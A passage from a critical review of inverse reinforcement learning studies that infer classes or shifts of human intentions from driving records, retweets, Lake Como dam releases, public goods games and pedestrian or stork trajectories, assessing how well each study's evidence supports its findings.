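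Ramponi and colleagues group people using EM, much as in the mixture models of the first section, but they assign each person to a class rather than each trip. Their likelihood also differs, because it measures how probable the estimated changes are under each reward, rather than the probability of the actions. A high likelihood therefore doesn't show that the reward predicts what the person will do next.

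The test of Σ-GIRL's grouping used simulated agents crossing a grid with puddles. Some agents walked through the puddles, while others avoided them by going round one way or the other. With the number of groups set to two, Σ-GIRL put the avoiders together despite their different routes, and it grouped agents more accurately than the EM mixture of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. It could not recover the right reward weights from the avoiders who took one particular route, but it could when data from both routes were pooled. This benefit of pooling is the main argument for grouping people by reward instead of by behaviour.

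### Ten drivers who only changed lanes

The ten drivers each drove 50 stretches of 40 seconds on three-lane highways, about 5.5 hours across all drivers. A controller handled speed and safe distances, so the drivers decided only when to change lanes. The reward had three features, all penalties. "Free right" applied in every tenth of a second when the driver could move to the right. "Lane change" subtracted 30 points at the start of each manoeuvre. "Distance front" shrank as the gap to the car ahead grew, and was zero when there was no car ahead.

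| Class | Drivers | Free right | Lane change | Distance front |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Alice, Eve, Grace | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Bob, Carol, Chuck, Dan, Erin | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | Craig | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Judy | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

Likmeta and colleagues describe class 1 as the best drivers, who keep right and overtake slow vehicles. Drivers in class 2 maintain a high speed and rarely use the right lane. Another driver, Craig, moves right at the first opportunity, and a driver called Judy is slow to change lanes.

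The weights depend on the units of the features. If the penalty for a lane change had been 1 point instead of 30, the same preference would have given Judy a lane-change weight of 0.99. So her weight of 0.81 does not measure the share of her motivation that comes from avoiding lane changes.

Adding classes always improves the fit. Likmeta and colleagues settled on four, and found that extra classes had weights close to those of existing ones. Comparing weights in this way is a useful check against too many classes, although two of the four already contain only one driver each. Those two drivers, Craig and Judy, never changed lanes to the left, so counting lane changes would also have identified them. Craig's weights are also extreme in the way Likmeta and colleagues warn about.

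Their checks use the same drives and the same simulator, with no independent information about the drivers, such as a questionnaire or an accident record, to compare with the classes. In one check, they trained an artificial driver on each recovered reward and compared its score with the humans' scores. Members of a class generally scored closer to the artificial driver than outsiders did, as one would expect, since the reward was fitted to the members. In class 2, which contains half of the drivers, the artificial driver did worst of all. They attribute this to the training and say it shows how hard recovered rewards are to evaluate.

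In another check, Likmeta and colleagues copied each driver's policy and used it to predict the behaviour of the other drivers in the same class. Some copies predicted badly, which the researchers interpret as a sign that drivers with the same intention can behave differently, as in the puddle test. But copies would also predict badly if the class combined drivers with different intentions, and nobody knows the true groups here.

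Likmeta and colleagues also ran k-means on each driver's average features and got different groups. Thirteen pairs of drivers share a reward class, and five of those pairs also share a k-means group. Two unrelated groupings of these sizes would have about 3.5 pairs in common on average. Likmeta and colleagues prefer the reward classes because k-means mixes Bob and Dan with the three "good" drivers. That argument is circular because those three were identified as a group using the reward classes.

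### A second look at the same drivers

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, analysed the same drives with a different method; Metelli worked on both papers. They reduced the 25 measurements to five. Three record whether there is a vehicle to the left, to the right and in front, one records whether the car is changing lanes, and one gives its speed in five levels. This leaves 80 possible states.

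Their method checks whether a hand-written reward could make a driver's behaviour optimal. The recordings do not cover every situation, so the method can give three answers. It rules out a reward that would fail no matter what happened in the unrecorded situations, confirms one that would succeed no matter what happened there, and otherwise leaves the question open. One reward penalised lane changes, a car in front, and a right lane that was not free. The method ruled this reward out for Alice, Eve, Grace and Craig, and left the question open for the other six drivers.

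Those four drivers make up exactly classes 1 and 3, which have large weights on free right. A difference between them and the other drivers therefore appears again under another method and much coarser preprocessing. This is the best evidence that any of these driver classes is stable.

This result is weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted. The original feature penalised drivers for staying out of a free right lane, whereas Lazzati and colleagues describe a penalty when the right lane is not free, which is nearly the opposite. A car in the rightmost lane has no free lane to its right, so if the code follows the description, the reward would penalise keeping right. That would explain why the drivers who keep right fail the test. But the method also ruled out the exact reverse of this reward for all ten drivers, so the sign can't fully explain the failure. Lazzati and colleagues caution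 that their reward differs from the original and that their states are coarser.

### Fourteen Twitter accounts

For the Twitter study, Likmeta and colleagues collected 468,304 posts from November 2018 to January 2019 by 14 accounts and the 5,745 accounts they followed. The only decision in the model is whether to retweet a post. The three reward features are the popularity of the post if the user retweets it (the average of its likes and retweets, rescaled for each user), the number of retweets among the last ten posts seen, and a measure of the time since the last retweet.

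The dataset does not show which posts a user saw. Likmeta and colleagues assumed that users saw each post from the accounts they followed with probability 0.01, so the posts treated as seen and ignored are largely a random sample drawn by the researchers. If no two users followed the same account, the sampling leaves an average of about 335 posts per user, enough for 17 trajectories of 20 posts. Likmeta and colleagues could easily have tested whether their results were stable by redrawing the sample and refitting, but they report only one set of results.

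They used three classes and do not explain the choice.

| Class | Accounts | Popularity | Number of retweets | Time since last retweet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Likmeta and colleagues describe class 1 as standard users who often retweet popular posts, class 2 as people who do not want to retweet too often, and class 3 as accounts that retweet everything popular.

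The first two descriptions cannot both follow from the weights. The time feature is 0.1 × (t − t₀) − 1, where t₀ is the time of the last retweet, so it grows as the user waits. Weights are never negative, so every class should prefer long gaps between retweets. This matches the description of class 2 but contradicts that of class 1. If the fit actually used the opposite sign from the one reported, the description of class 1 would make sense, but class 2 would then have the strongest preference for short gaps. Class 2 also has the largest weight on the number of retweets, which Likmeta and colleagues associate with spammers.

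Unlike the driver classes, the Twitter user classes can be compared with some outside facts. Accounts in class 1 follow many others and have fewer followers, while those in class 2 follow few. Neither number is a reward feature, but the number of accounts followed isn't a fully independent check, because users who follow more accounts get a longer simulated feed, which affects their trajectories.

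Ramponi and colleagues, who first published the Twitter result, looked up the four accounts in class 3 and found a bot, a company and two human resources managers. They call all four commercial. No other Twitter class comes as close to matching something known independently. But they looked up the accounts after fitting the model, and they do not give the types of the other ten, so readers can't tell whether commercial accounts are concentrated in class 3. For a blind check, they would have had to label all 14 accounts before fitting.

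The two papers report identical weights and class sizes, but Ramponi and colleagues describe trajectories of 10 posts and Likmeta and colleagues describe trajectories of 20. Fits to trajectories of such different lengths would be unlikely to agree to two decimals. More likely, both papers report the same fit and one description is wrong, so the second paper does not count as a replication.

### Sixty-five years of water from Lake Como

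The dam at Lake Como stores snowmelt for farms downstream, which need it most in summer. A fuller lake is more likely to flood the city of Como, which is at the lowest point of the shore. Whoever sets the daily release has to balance the farms' need for water against the risk of flooding. The lake's level, inflow and release were recorded every day from 1946 to 2010.

Likmeta and colleagues treat each year as one trajectory and look for change points, the years in which the reward changes. The reward stays fixed within a year, unlike in the switching models that later sections apply to mice. They set the number of periods, K, in advance. The algorithm fits one reward to each of the 2,145 possible runs of consecutive years and scores how well that reward makes the changes cancel. It then builds the best division from the best divisions of shorter stretches. For example, the best way to split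 the first 40 years into three periods is the best way to split some shorter stretch into two, plus one more period up to year 40. Five periods allow 635,376 divisions, and this procedure finds the best-scoring one without trying them all. Unlike EM, the search for change points doesn't depend on a random start. However, the yearly scores are probably rough, because a single year gives no repeats from which to estimate the noise.

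With a single period, the weights mildly favour flood control. To check this, Likmeta and colleagues compared the historical releases with previously computed policies that trade off floods against water shortages as efficiently as possible. The historical releases were close to these policies, and they limited floods well by accepting more shortages. This supports the average weights, but not the division into periods.

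With five periods, the divisions fall at the start of 1950, 1960, 1989 and 2003. Likmeta and colleagues describe the first two periods as a time when operators were learning to run the new dam and preferred to avoid floods.

| Years | Flood risk | Water supply | Drought risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1946–2010, one period | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1960–1988 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1989–2002 | 0.94 | 0.06 shared with drought risk | 0.06 shared with water supply |
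| 2003–2010 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Two of the four change points fit documented events. The lake reached its highest recorded level in a 1987 flood, and there were unprecedented droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006. Likmeta and colleagues wonder why the flood-averse period starts in 1989 and not in 1988. If the four change points had fallen at random, the chance of one in 2003 and another between 1987 and 1989 would be just under 1%. That figure overstates the evidence for the model, because the events and the margin of error were chosen with the change points already known. Even so, the timing is probably not a coincidence.

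The algorithm did not use the dates of these events, but the researchers did when they chose K, the number of periods. The fit improved a lot from one period to two and only gradually after that. They took this to support four or five periods, and chose five because it was the easiest to interpret given the lake's history, so the match with that history is partly a result of selection. They also say that they needed expert knowledge to judge whether a division was reasonable.

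The general idea that floods and droughts change the operator's priorities predated the fit. In *Modelling water operators' time varying risk aversion* (2016), Mason, Giuliani and colleagues simulated 50 years of operation at Lake Como on the hypothesis that extreme conditions shift the balance between objectives. Giuliani also worked on the change-point study. An early version of that study, *Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), presents changing intentions as the reason for developing the method, not as a finding. The advance prediction counts for something, but it concerned the kind of change and not the years in which it would occur.

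### What "flood control" can mean

Even if the change points are real, it is not clear that preferences changed. The features determine what the model can express, and the lake has only three. In the published formulas, the flood penalty is meant to shrink as the daily release rises from 5 to 120, and the drought penalty grows as the release rises from 5 to 500. Likmeta and colleagues describe these as penalties for releasing little when the lake is high and a lot when it is low, but the formulas do not contain the lake's level. If the code follows them, a high flood weight only means a taste for larger releases, and a high drought weight a taste for smaller ones. (The formula for the supply deficit is positive when the release exceeds demand, presumably a misprint.)

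Smaller releases are to be expected in a drought. The fitted policy accounts for the lake's level, inflow, demand and the last two releases, but only through a linear formula. In unusually dry years that formula can change simply because the lake spends more time at levels where a different line fits best. Likmeta and colleagues acknowledge that either the operator's aims or the environment may change over time, and their model represents both as a change of intention.

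The model can also represent other motives only through these three features. Eight hydroelectric plants draw on the river below the dam, but no feature represents electricity. If the operator had begun to release water at times that suited the plants, the model could only have represented this as a change in how much the operator cared about floods, farms or droughts. The dam probably had more than one operator in 65 years, so a change point could mark the arrival of a successor. The 0.94 on flood risk is another extreme weight, which can indicate a badly designed reward.

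A later study of the lake, *Integrating Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Direct Policy Search* (Giuliani and Castelletti, 2024), used a simpler model. It inferred a trade-off between flood control and water supply from historical operation, then computed the best policy for that trade-off. Under this policy, the simulated lake closely followed the real one. This is a more demanding test than checking for a vanishing gradient, because the recovered reward has to reproduce what happened. The same test could decide whether the change points matter. One could fit the weights for 1989–2002 on some of those years, simulate the others, and check whether these weights do better than the weights for the whole record.

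## Players in repeated public goods games

In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows what each player saw before each choice, whereas the records of drivers and dam operators leave out some of what they reacted to. Economists had also sorted players of one such game, the public goods game, into types long before anyone fitted reward classes to it, so the reward classes can be compared with an independent classification.

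### Why contributing helps the group and costs the player

In each round of a linear public goods game, every member of a group receives e tokens and decides how many of them, c, to put into a shared project. The player then earns

e − c + μ × (everyone's contributions added together)

where μ, a number between 0 and 1, is what each token in the project pays to every member. With four players, 10 tokens each and μ = 0.4, a contributed token pays the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, who ends up 0.6 worse off.

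| The player | Earns if the other three contribute everything | Earns if the other three contribute nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributes 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Contributes 0 | 22 | 10 |

A player who contributes everything earns 6 tokens less than by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Yet each of the four players earns 16 tokens if everyone contributes everything and only 10 if nobody contributes. Players who care only about their own earnings and know which round is the last should contribute nothing from the start. In experiments, however, average contributions usually begin well above zero and then decline.

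### Ten studies, aligned and grouped

In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Schubert and Engel (2025; revised analysis January 2026) asked whether players who seem erratic could be switching between goals. They pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people from ten published studies. The games lasted 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds, and after each round players saw the average contribution of the others in their group.

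The researchers sorted the players into groups before fitting any reward function. They used a distance called dynamic time warping to compare players on two series, the player's own contributions and the average contribution of the others. Suppose one player contributes 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 and another contributes 10, 10, 10, 10, 0. If we compare them round by round, they differ by 10 tokens in the third and fourth rounds. Dynamic time warping can match one round in one series to several in the other, so the tens line up with tens and the zeros with zeros, and the distance is zero.

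This suits players who give up on cooperation at different moments. But when players know which round is the last, someone who stops contributing in round 3 may be disappointed, while someone who stops in round 9 may be taking advantage of the game being nearly over. The researchers acknowledge that their distance measure treats the two as alike.

Players in the ten-round games fell into six groups. The separation score in the table compares a player's distance to their own group with their distance to the nearest other group. It is close to 1 for a clearly separate group and 0 for players on the border between two groups.

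| Group | Contributions | Separation score | Held-out log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free riders | Low throughout | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Switchers | Jump between high and low | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Threshold switchers | High, then a sudden drop to almost nothing | 0.10 | −0.59 |
| Farsighted free riders | High, then falling, lowest at the end | 0.05 | −0.88 |
| Unconditional cooperators | High even when others give little | 0.29 | −0.67 |
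| Consistent cooperators | High while others also give a lot | 0.48 | −0.33 |

Free riders and consistent cooperators are clearly separate from the other groups, but the Switchers, which the revision presents as its main discovery, are on average not separate at all. Overall, 27% of players were closer to another group than to their own.

Hausladen and colleagues used judgement to settle on six groups. In the 2025 draft, the statistical scores were best at ten groups, which they rejected because several had fewer than 30 members, although two of the six groups they kept had only 20 and 15. In the revision, the scores were best at five groups, but they still used six. Between the two versions, the most volatile group shrank from 156 of the 362 ten-round players to 123, and its name changed from "Volatile Explorers" to "Switchers".

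The revision also tests stability by regrouping random 80% samples of the players. The new groupings agreed closely with the original, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is chance. But players returned to their own group in 30% of the samples, against 17% by chance. These two results are unlikely to both be right. Perhaps the code did not match the arbitrary group numbers across samples before counting returns. If so, the groups are fairly stable under resampling, though not necessarily under other methods.

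### What the reward model added

Hausladen and colleagues then fitted hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the switching model of Zhu and colleagues. The state is the other players' average contribution and the action is the player's own contribution, each divided into five levels. They fitted the model to all players pooled together to choose K, then refitted it within each group, starting from the pooled result, so each group has its own pair of reward functions. They argue that grouping similar players first helps EM converge. In both versions of the paper, they leave the question of what the model would recover without the grouping to future work.

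They chose two intentions. As the number of intentions, K, rose from one to five, the held-out log-likelihood improved by 0.66, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.19. The Bayesian information criterion, for which lower is better, rose at every step, and least from one to two. Taken at face value, it favours one intention rather than two. But the criterion should be computed from the log-likelihood summed over all decisions, and gains this small are presumably averages per decision. Summed over thousands of decisions, they would outweigh the penalty at every step, and the criterion would favour five intentions, the most tried, rather than two.

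The intention whose probability peaks when the player's contributions peak is called "cooperative", and the other is called "defecting". Neither version shows the reward functions, so the names describe what players did more than what they valued. For free riders and consistent cooperators, one intention dominates almost throughout. The draft notes that simple rules, such as a constant high or low contribution in 90% of rounds, would identify these players anyway.

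The reward model's main addition is its account of the Switchers, who change intention in roughly half of all rounds. The researchers take this as a distinct way of deciding and not as noise. The arithmetic of the model points the other way. If a player leaves either intention with probability 0.5 in every round, the intention in one round carries no information about the next. Each choice is then an independent draw from

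π(a | s) = ½ π(a | s, cooperative) + ½ π(a | s, defecting)

which is a single policy. By the formula of Cao and colleagues, some single reward function produces exactly that policy. At a switching rate of 50%, two alternating goals and one goal with noisy choices are the same model.

The measured rates for Switchers are 39–48%, so a little memory may remain. However, the definition of a Switcher also requires a correlation below 0.15 between one round and the next, which selects the groups whose behaviour a hidden intention can explain least. Their log-likelihood is also consistent with near-random choice. For a player who uses only the highest and lowest levels, a coin toss between the two would score −0.69 per decision, and the two-intention model scored −0.72 on the ten-round Switchers. The comparison is rough because some of them also chose levels in between. A one-intention model fitted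 to the Switchers alone would settle the question, but the revision does not report one.

The switching rates in the other groups are also hard to interpret. In the draft, consistent cooperators leave their cooperative intention in 29% of rounds, although the probability that they hold it is close to 1. Even if they always returned in the next round, a chain with that rate would spend at most 78% of its time in the cooperative intention in the long run. The 48% rate among volatile players also looks less remarkable when people who hardly change what they do have a rate of 29%.

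### Players who are still learning

The researchers tested other ways of grouping players and other values of K, but they did not fit an ordinary reinforcement learning model, in which players try contributions and repeat those that paid well. The switching model does not take payoffs as an input. The draft uses reinforcement learning only to interpret the groups after the fit, for example by describing the volatile players as people experimenting with different contributions.

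Economists disagree about why contributions decline, so a learning model is the obvious rival. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* describes two explanations. In one, people are willing to cooperate but become discouraged when others give less than they expected. In the other, people start out confused and gradually learn what earns them more.

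Several studies support learning as an explanation for the decline in cooperation. In *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (2015), a rule in which players try to raise their own income explained individual choices best. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* reaches the same conclusion from the speed of decline in 237 published games. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people played with computers that chose at random. They still learned to earn more, even though they had no human partners to disappoint them.

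A player who is still learning which contributions earn the most could well jump between high and low ones in the early rounds. The researchers suggest that Switchers may be uncertain players who settle down with experience. This is close to the learning account and gives no reason to prefer an explanation based on two hidden goals. If a learning model predicted the held-out choices as well as the switching model did, we would not need to assume that Switchers alternate between intentions to explain their behaviour.

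### The types that economists had already found

Researchers usually classify players by how much they say in advance they would contribute, not by how a game unfolds. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked players how much they would give for each possible average contribution of the others. Half were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and a third were free riders. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications, totalling more than 7,000 observations, and found the same broad pattern, with about 61% conditional cooperators and 19% free riders.

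Other methods give similar results. In *Experiments investigating cooperative types in humans*, Kurzban and Houser (2005) classified 63% of players as reciprocators, who contribute more when they believe others will, and also found cooperators and free riders. In *Identifying discrete behavioural types*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2018) clustered strategies from six earlier studies and found four types that cover about 90% of participants.

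Free riders therefore appear under very different methods, which makes them the best-supported class here. Conditional cooperators are the most common type in the earlier work, but none of the six groups corresponds to them. A conditional cooperator would contribute a lot throughout a game with generous partners but stop contributing in a game with free riders. Grouping by whole trajectories, including the others' contributions, puts these two games in different groups, so the groups partly describe how a player's partners behaved.

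The researchers report that 58% of players were conditional cooperators, close to the 61% that Thöni and Volk found. But the 58% comes from a separate check, which counted anyone who gave between 10% and 90% of the endowment in the first round as a conditional cooperator. Players had not yet seen anyone else's contribution at that point, so the agreement means little. The revision also compares its 28% share of full contributors with a 10% share from the same review, but the 2025 draft identifies that 10% as "triangle" cooperators, who give more as others give more up to a point and then give less.

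Unlike the free riders, the threshold switchers form a single group only after time warping. Round-by-round distances split them into several groups according to when they drop. The researchers located the largest change in each player's contributions to show that the drops can come at any time. Nearly half of these changes came at the very beginning or end of the ten rounds, and the rest were spread between. But every uneven series has a largest change, so erratic players would also produce such a spread. A better test would be whether the drop tends to follow a fall in the other players' contributions.

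When the researchers applied three older grouping methods to their data, each divided the players differently. They prefer time warping because its groups look cleaner. That is a reason to use it for description, but the disagreement between methods is evidence against treating the six groups as kinds of people. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) adds to the doubt. It studied ten-round games in 134 Honduran villages, and clustering whole trajectories supported only two groups, one on a low path of cooperation and one on a high path.

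The Honduran study classified 48% of players as conditional cooperators, 9% as free riders and 40% as "other". The Switchers are meant to account for people like this last group, who fit no standard type. *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* found inconsistent behaviour outside the laboratory. Members had a usual role, such as helping or benefiting, but many alternated from one order to the next. Both results make it credible that people behave inconsistently, but neither requires two reward functions to explain it.

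### One study supplies most of the Switchers

The researchers grouped the players separately for each game length but reported no comparison by study. Free riders and consistent cooperators appeared at all four lengths, and switchers at three.

| Rounds | Players | Source | Switchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1,110 | One study, groups of 10, 40 and 100 | 456 (41%) |
| 10 | 362 | Three studies, groups of 4 | 123 (34%) |
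| 20 | 498 | Two studies, groups of 3 to 5, some with punishment | 49 (10%) |
| 30 | 968 | Four studies, groups of 4 | 0 |

The revision's headline figure, that 21% of all players are Switchers, counts everyone in the groups whose averages pass the thresholds, so it may include individuals who do not pass them. Almost three quarters of these Switchers come from the one study with seven rounds. One person's contribution barely changes the average in a group of 100, so those players faced a rather different problem from players in groups of four.

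The researchers suggest that Switchers become rarer in longer games because people settle down. An earlier summary of a talk on the project (Hausladen, 2025) listed evidence that longer games make intentions more volatile. The two statements use different measures but imply opposite effects of game length. The pooled data cannot show which is right, because each game length comes from different studies with different group sizes or rules.

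The decline could also come from how Switchers are defined. Someone who wavers for seven rounds and then settles counts as a Switcher in a seven-round game but probably not in a thirty-round one. The existing thirty-round records could be used to check this, by regrouping those 968 players on their first seven rounds alone. If players settle with experience, many of them should then be classed as Switchers. If hardly any are, the Switchers are more likely a product of the one study that supplied most of them.

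## Pedestrians

Researchers often use IRL to predict where pedestrians will go next, mainly so that robots and self-driving cars can avoid them. Very little of this work fits a mixture of reward functions. Most models use one reward function for everyone or a separate one for each person. The closest thing to a mixture fitted to real pedestrians has classes that differ only in destination, and the researchers chose the destinations by hand.

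### Three meanings of "intention"

Papers on pedestrians use "intention" to mean a destination, one person's reward weights, or a reward class that many people share. A destination, such as the far corner of an intersection, can change with every walk. One person's weights might reflect a stronger dislike of passing close to strangers than most people have, which should persist across walks. A shared class groups people who make roughly the same trade-off, such as taking a longer route to keep their distance. The question of how many types of pedestrian there are applies only to shared classes.

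*Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) models people walking near a robot as having several discrete behaviour modes. It learns one set of weights for each mode from demonstrations, using features such as speed and distance to others, and everyone in a mode shares those weights. The modes are built into the design, so fitting the model can't reveal new ones.

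### Which corner a walker is heading for

Shen, Habibi and How (2018), in *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections*, fitted destinations to 484 trajectories from three intersections in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The reward for being at place x with goal λ is

R(x; λ) = w · ψ(x) + R_λ(x)

The first part scores the surroundings. Its features ψ record whether a location is road, sidewalk, crosswalk or obstacle. They also record what lies one and three metres away, because people will walk on the road near a crosswalk but not far from one. The second part rises as the walker gets closer to the goal. A separate penalty discourages sharp turns.

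The weights w are the same for everyone, and EM infers the goal of each trajectory. This is a mixture reward model with one class per goal, but the researchers specified the classes by marking the possible goals on the map, four of them at the first intersection. They also fixed the obstacle weight at −2.5, gave sidewalks no penalty, and required a road penalty of at least 0.5. The fitted road penalty was larger than this minimum, so the aversion to roads came from the data. The paper gives no other fitted weights.

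Shen and colleagues also use an unusual E step, dividing each trajectory's log-likelihood by √N + 10, where N is the number of steps, before computing the probability of each goal. For a walk of 100 steps, this turns odds of 1,000 to 1 into 1.4 to 1. They do not explain the division, but it counteracts a problem they describe in earlier models, which become too confident when someone whose goal is one corner first walks towards another.

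In the test, the model predicted the next five seconds of a walk from the first 2.5 seconds. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and real paths. The baseline learns typical movements from trajectories at the test intersection, without a reward function.

| Tested at | Weights from A | Weights from B | Weights from C | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection A | 1.44 | 1.36 | 1.67 | 2.44 |
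| Intersection B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Intersection C | 1.70 | 1.67 | 2.03 | 3.60 |

The weights carry over to new people and places, which few other studies of real behaviour have tested. At intersection C, weights fitted elsewhere predict better than weights fitted at C. Shen and colleagues write that the model trained at C still beats the baseline, but at B it does slightly worse than the baseline. However, the model also used hand-picked goals and the same constraints at the new intersections. Testing a version with hand-set weights would have shown how much the fitted weights contribute.

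Unlike other hidden classes, a walker's destination can be checked by seeing where the walker ended up. Shen and colleagues could therefore have reported how often the most probable corner was the right one, but they show two successful examples instead.

### A set of weights for each walker

Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, gave each pedestrian their own weights for three features, which were distance to the goal, distance to other people, and control effort. Their method simulates a group of walkers who respond to one another, compares one person's average features with the recorded ones, and adjusts that person's weights to reduce the difference. It then does the same for the next person, and keeps cycling through the group until the weights converge.

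The paper's new dataset, Speedway, comes from a laser scanner at a busy campus intersection. The paper reports 500 trajectories, but only 20 recorded walks remained after cleaning, five in each of four directions. The researchers combined these three at a time, so each walk appears in 75 of the 500 scenes. Unless all 20 people crossed at the same time, most scenes combine people who never met, so the distance between them can't reflect a wish to avoid each other. If the evaluation's 60–40 split divided scenes rather than people, nearly every walk in the test set was also in the training set.

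On Speedway, the predicted position was off by 0.26 metres on average, compared with 0.40 metres for a single reward shared by everyone and 0.29 metres for the best neural networks. The abstract reports a more than twofold improvement over the shared reward on this dataset, but going from 0.40 to 0.26 metres is only about a 1.5-fold improvement. The error does more than halve on some older recordings, such as one outside a hotel, where it falls from 0.68 to 0.13 metres.

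This comparison changes two things, because walkers also respond to each other in the model with personal weights. A model with mutual responses and shared weights would separate the two effects. Chandra and colleagues justify personal weights by saying that some people are more averse to risk than others. However, they report prediction errors and not the weights, so readers cannot tell whether the 20 walkers differed in this way.

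People can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with reward. *Forecasting Interactive Dynamics of Pedestrians with Fictitious Play* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimated each person's walking speed and body orientation from their appearance in an image, and used the same reward weights for everyone. The model, which also accounts for how pedestrians respond to each other, predicted movements 25% better than an earlier forecasting method.

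A walker can also take a detour without changing goals. *Global path preference and local response* (2023) splits one reward into two parts, one for what walkers consider when planning the whole route and one for what they notice on the way. Adding visible greenery to the second part improved predictions of pedestrians' real routes. As with the Singapore taxis, a switching model that lacked this feature might have needed a second reward function.

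### Mixtures tested on simulations and storks

The methods that come closest to discovering types of pedestrian have not been tested on pedestrian data. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) used neural networks as reward functions, inferred the number of classes with a Dirichlet process, and tested the method on three simulated benchmarks. A later paper, *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022), tested its method on four simulated robotics tasks and a synthetic driver. Neither paper includes data from real people.

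The later paper illustrates "intention" with a driver who may be going to any of three places. All three routes share a road until the first exit, so the driver's behaviour before that exit cannot reveal the class. The same holds for pedestrians with different destinations who start along the same sidewalk.

Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, illustrate another difficulty with an imaginary shopping mall. Two shoppers want to reach the same electronics store, but one walks straight there and the other keeps turning into side corridors. They have the same reward but different values of β, the consistency parameter of the softmax policy. If a shopper with β = 1 takes the direct route with probability 0.8, one with β = 0.3 takes it with probability 0.6. A mixture that gives everyone the same β can fit the wanderer only with a different reward function, so it may create a separate class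 for people who are merely less consistent.

Their model therefore gives each trajectory one of K rewards and one of H levels of consistency. It rescales all rewards to a common size so that a difference in consistency cannot be mistaken for a difference in scale. They prove that, under certain conditions, sufficiently long trajectories determine the rewards, the levels and the share of trajectories with each combination. They also prove that a mixture with the same number of components but only one level of consistency cannot reproduce the same behaviour.

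The real data cover 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. A model with four rewards and three levels of consistency scored better on the Bayesian information criterion than models with a single level of consistency. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a class that migrates south-west, and older birds to a class that stays in the north. Age is not part of the reward model, so it can be used as an outside check on the classes. But this check mainly shows that older birds stay north more often, which could be seen from their positions alone.

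### Walkers who had been told what to want

If experimenters tell people what to pursue, they can check whether the recovered reward agrees. *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior* (Rothkopf and Ballard, 2013) introduced a method that estimates how much weight people give to following a path, approaching targets and avoiding obstacles when they do all three at once. The method was tested on a simulated walker with known weights. From a single 40-metre walk, it recovered the weights with an average error within 0.02, on a scale where the three weights add up to one. As in the puddle test of Σ-GIRL, the same weights could produce very different paths, especially when the walker was rewarded only for avoiding obstacles.

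In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied a refined version to 25 students who walked through a virtual room wearing a headset. The room contained a path, 12 targets and 12 obstacles. The students were told to follow the path only, to follow it and avoid the obstacles, to follow it and collect the targets, or to do all three. Each student made four walks under each instruction. Relevant targets set off a fanfare, relevant obstacles set off a buzzer, and irrelevant objects made a neutral sound.

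The model adds up the value of every object in the room:

Q(s,a) = Σ rₙ γₙᵈ

where rₙ is the reward for that type of object, γₙ is its own discount factor, and d is the distance to the object after action a. All the rewards are active at once, so this is neither a mixture nor a switching model. With the average values fitted to the full task, an obstacle one step away counts about twice as much as a target at the same distance, but at five steps only about a quarter more.

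Zhang and colleagues fitted the reward weights separately for each student and instruction. On average, obstacles had more weight when students had to avoid them, and targets had more weight when students had to collect them. To predict each student's weights for walks with all three tasks, they combined the target weight from the walks with targets, the obstacle weight from the walks with obstacles, and the average of the two path weights. After rescaling, these predictions nearly matched the weights fitted to the three-task walks.

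| Average weight | Targets | Obstacles (sign reversed) | Path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined from two simpler tasks | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
| Fitted to the full task | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |

This is the best evidence from pedestrians that recovered weights can describe what people are trying to do, because the experimenters knew the instructions independently of the fit and the full task used new arrangements of objects. However, the table compares averages over 25 students, which could agree even if the weights of individual students did not. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, although an earlier experiment with varied orders had found no obvious effect of order.

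The weights for things the students had not been told to care about varied across tasks. The students still gave obstacles some weight when they were irrelevant, perhaps out of habit. Pedestrians on an ordinary street get no instructions, so a modeller cannot tell which of their recovered weights would be stable.

The experiment also does not show that a mixture could have found the four instructions by itself, because Zhang and colleagues gave the model labels that grouped the walks. The data are public, so anyone could remove the labels, fit a mixture to all 400 walks, and compare the resulting classes with the instructions.

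### What prediction accuracy measures

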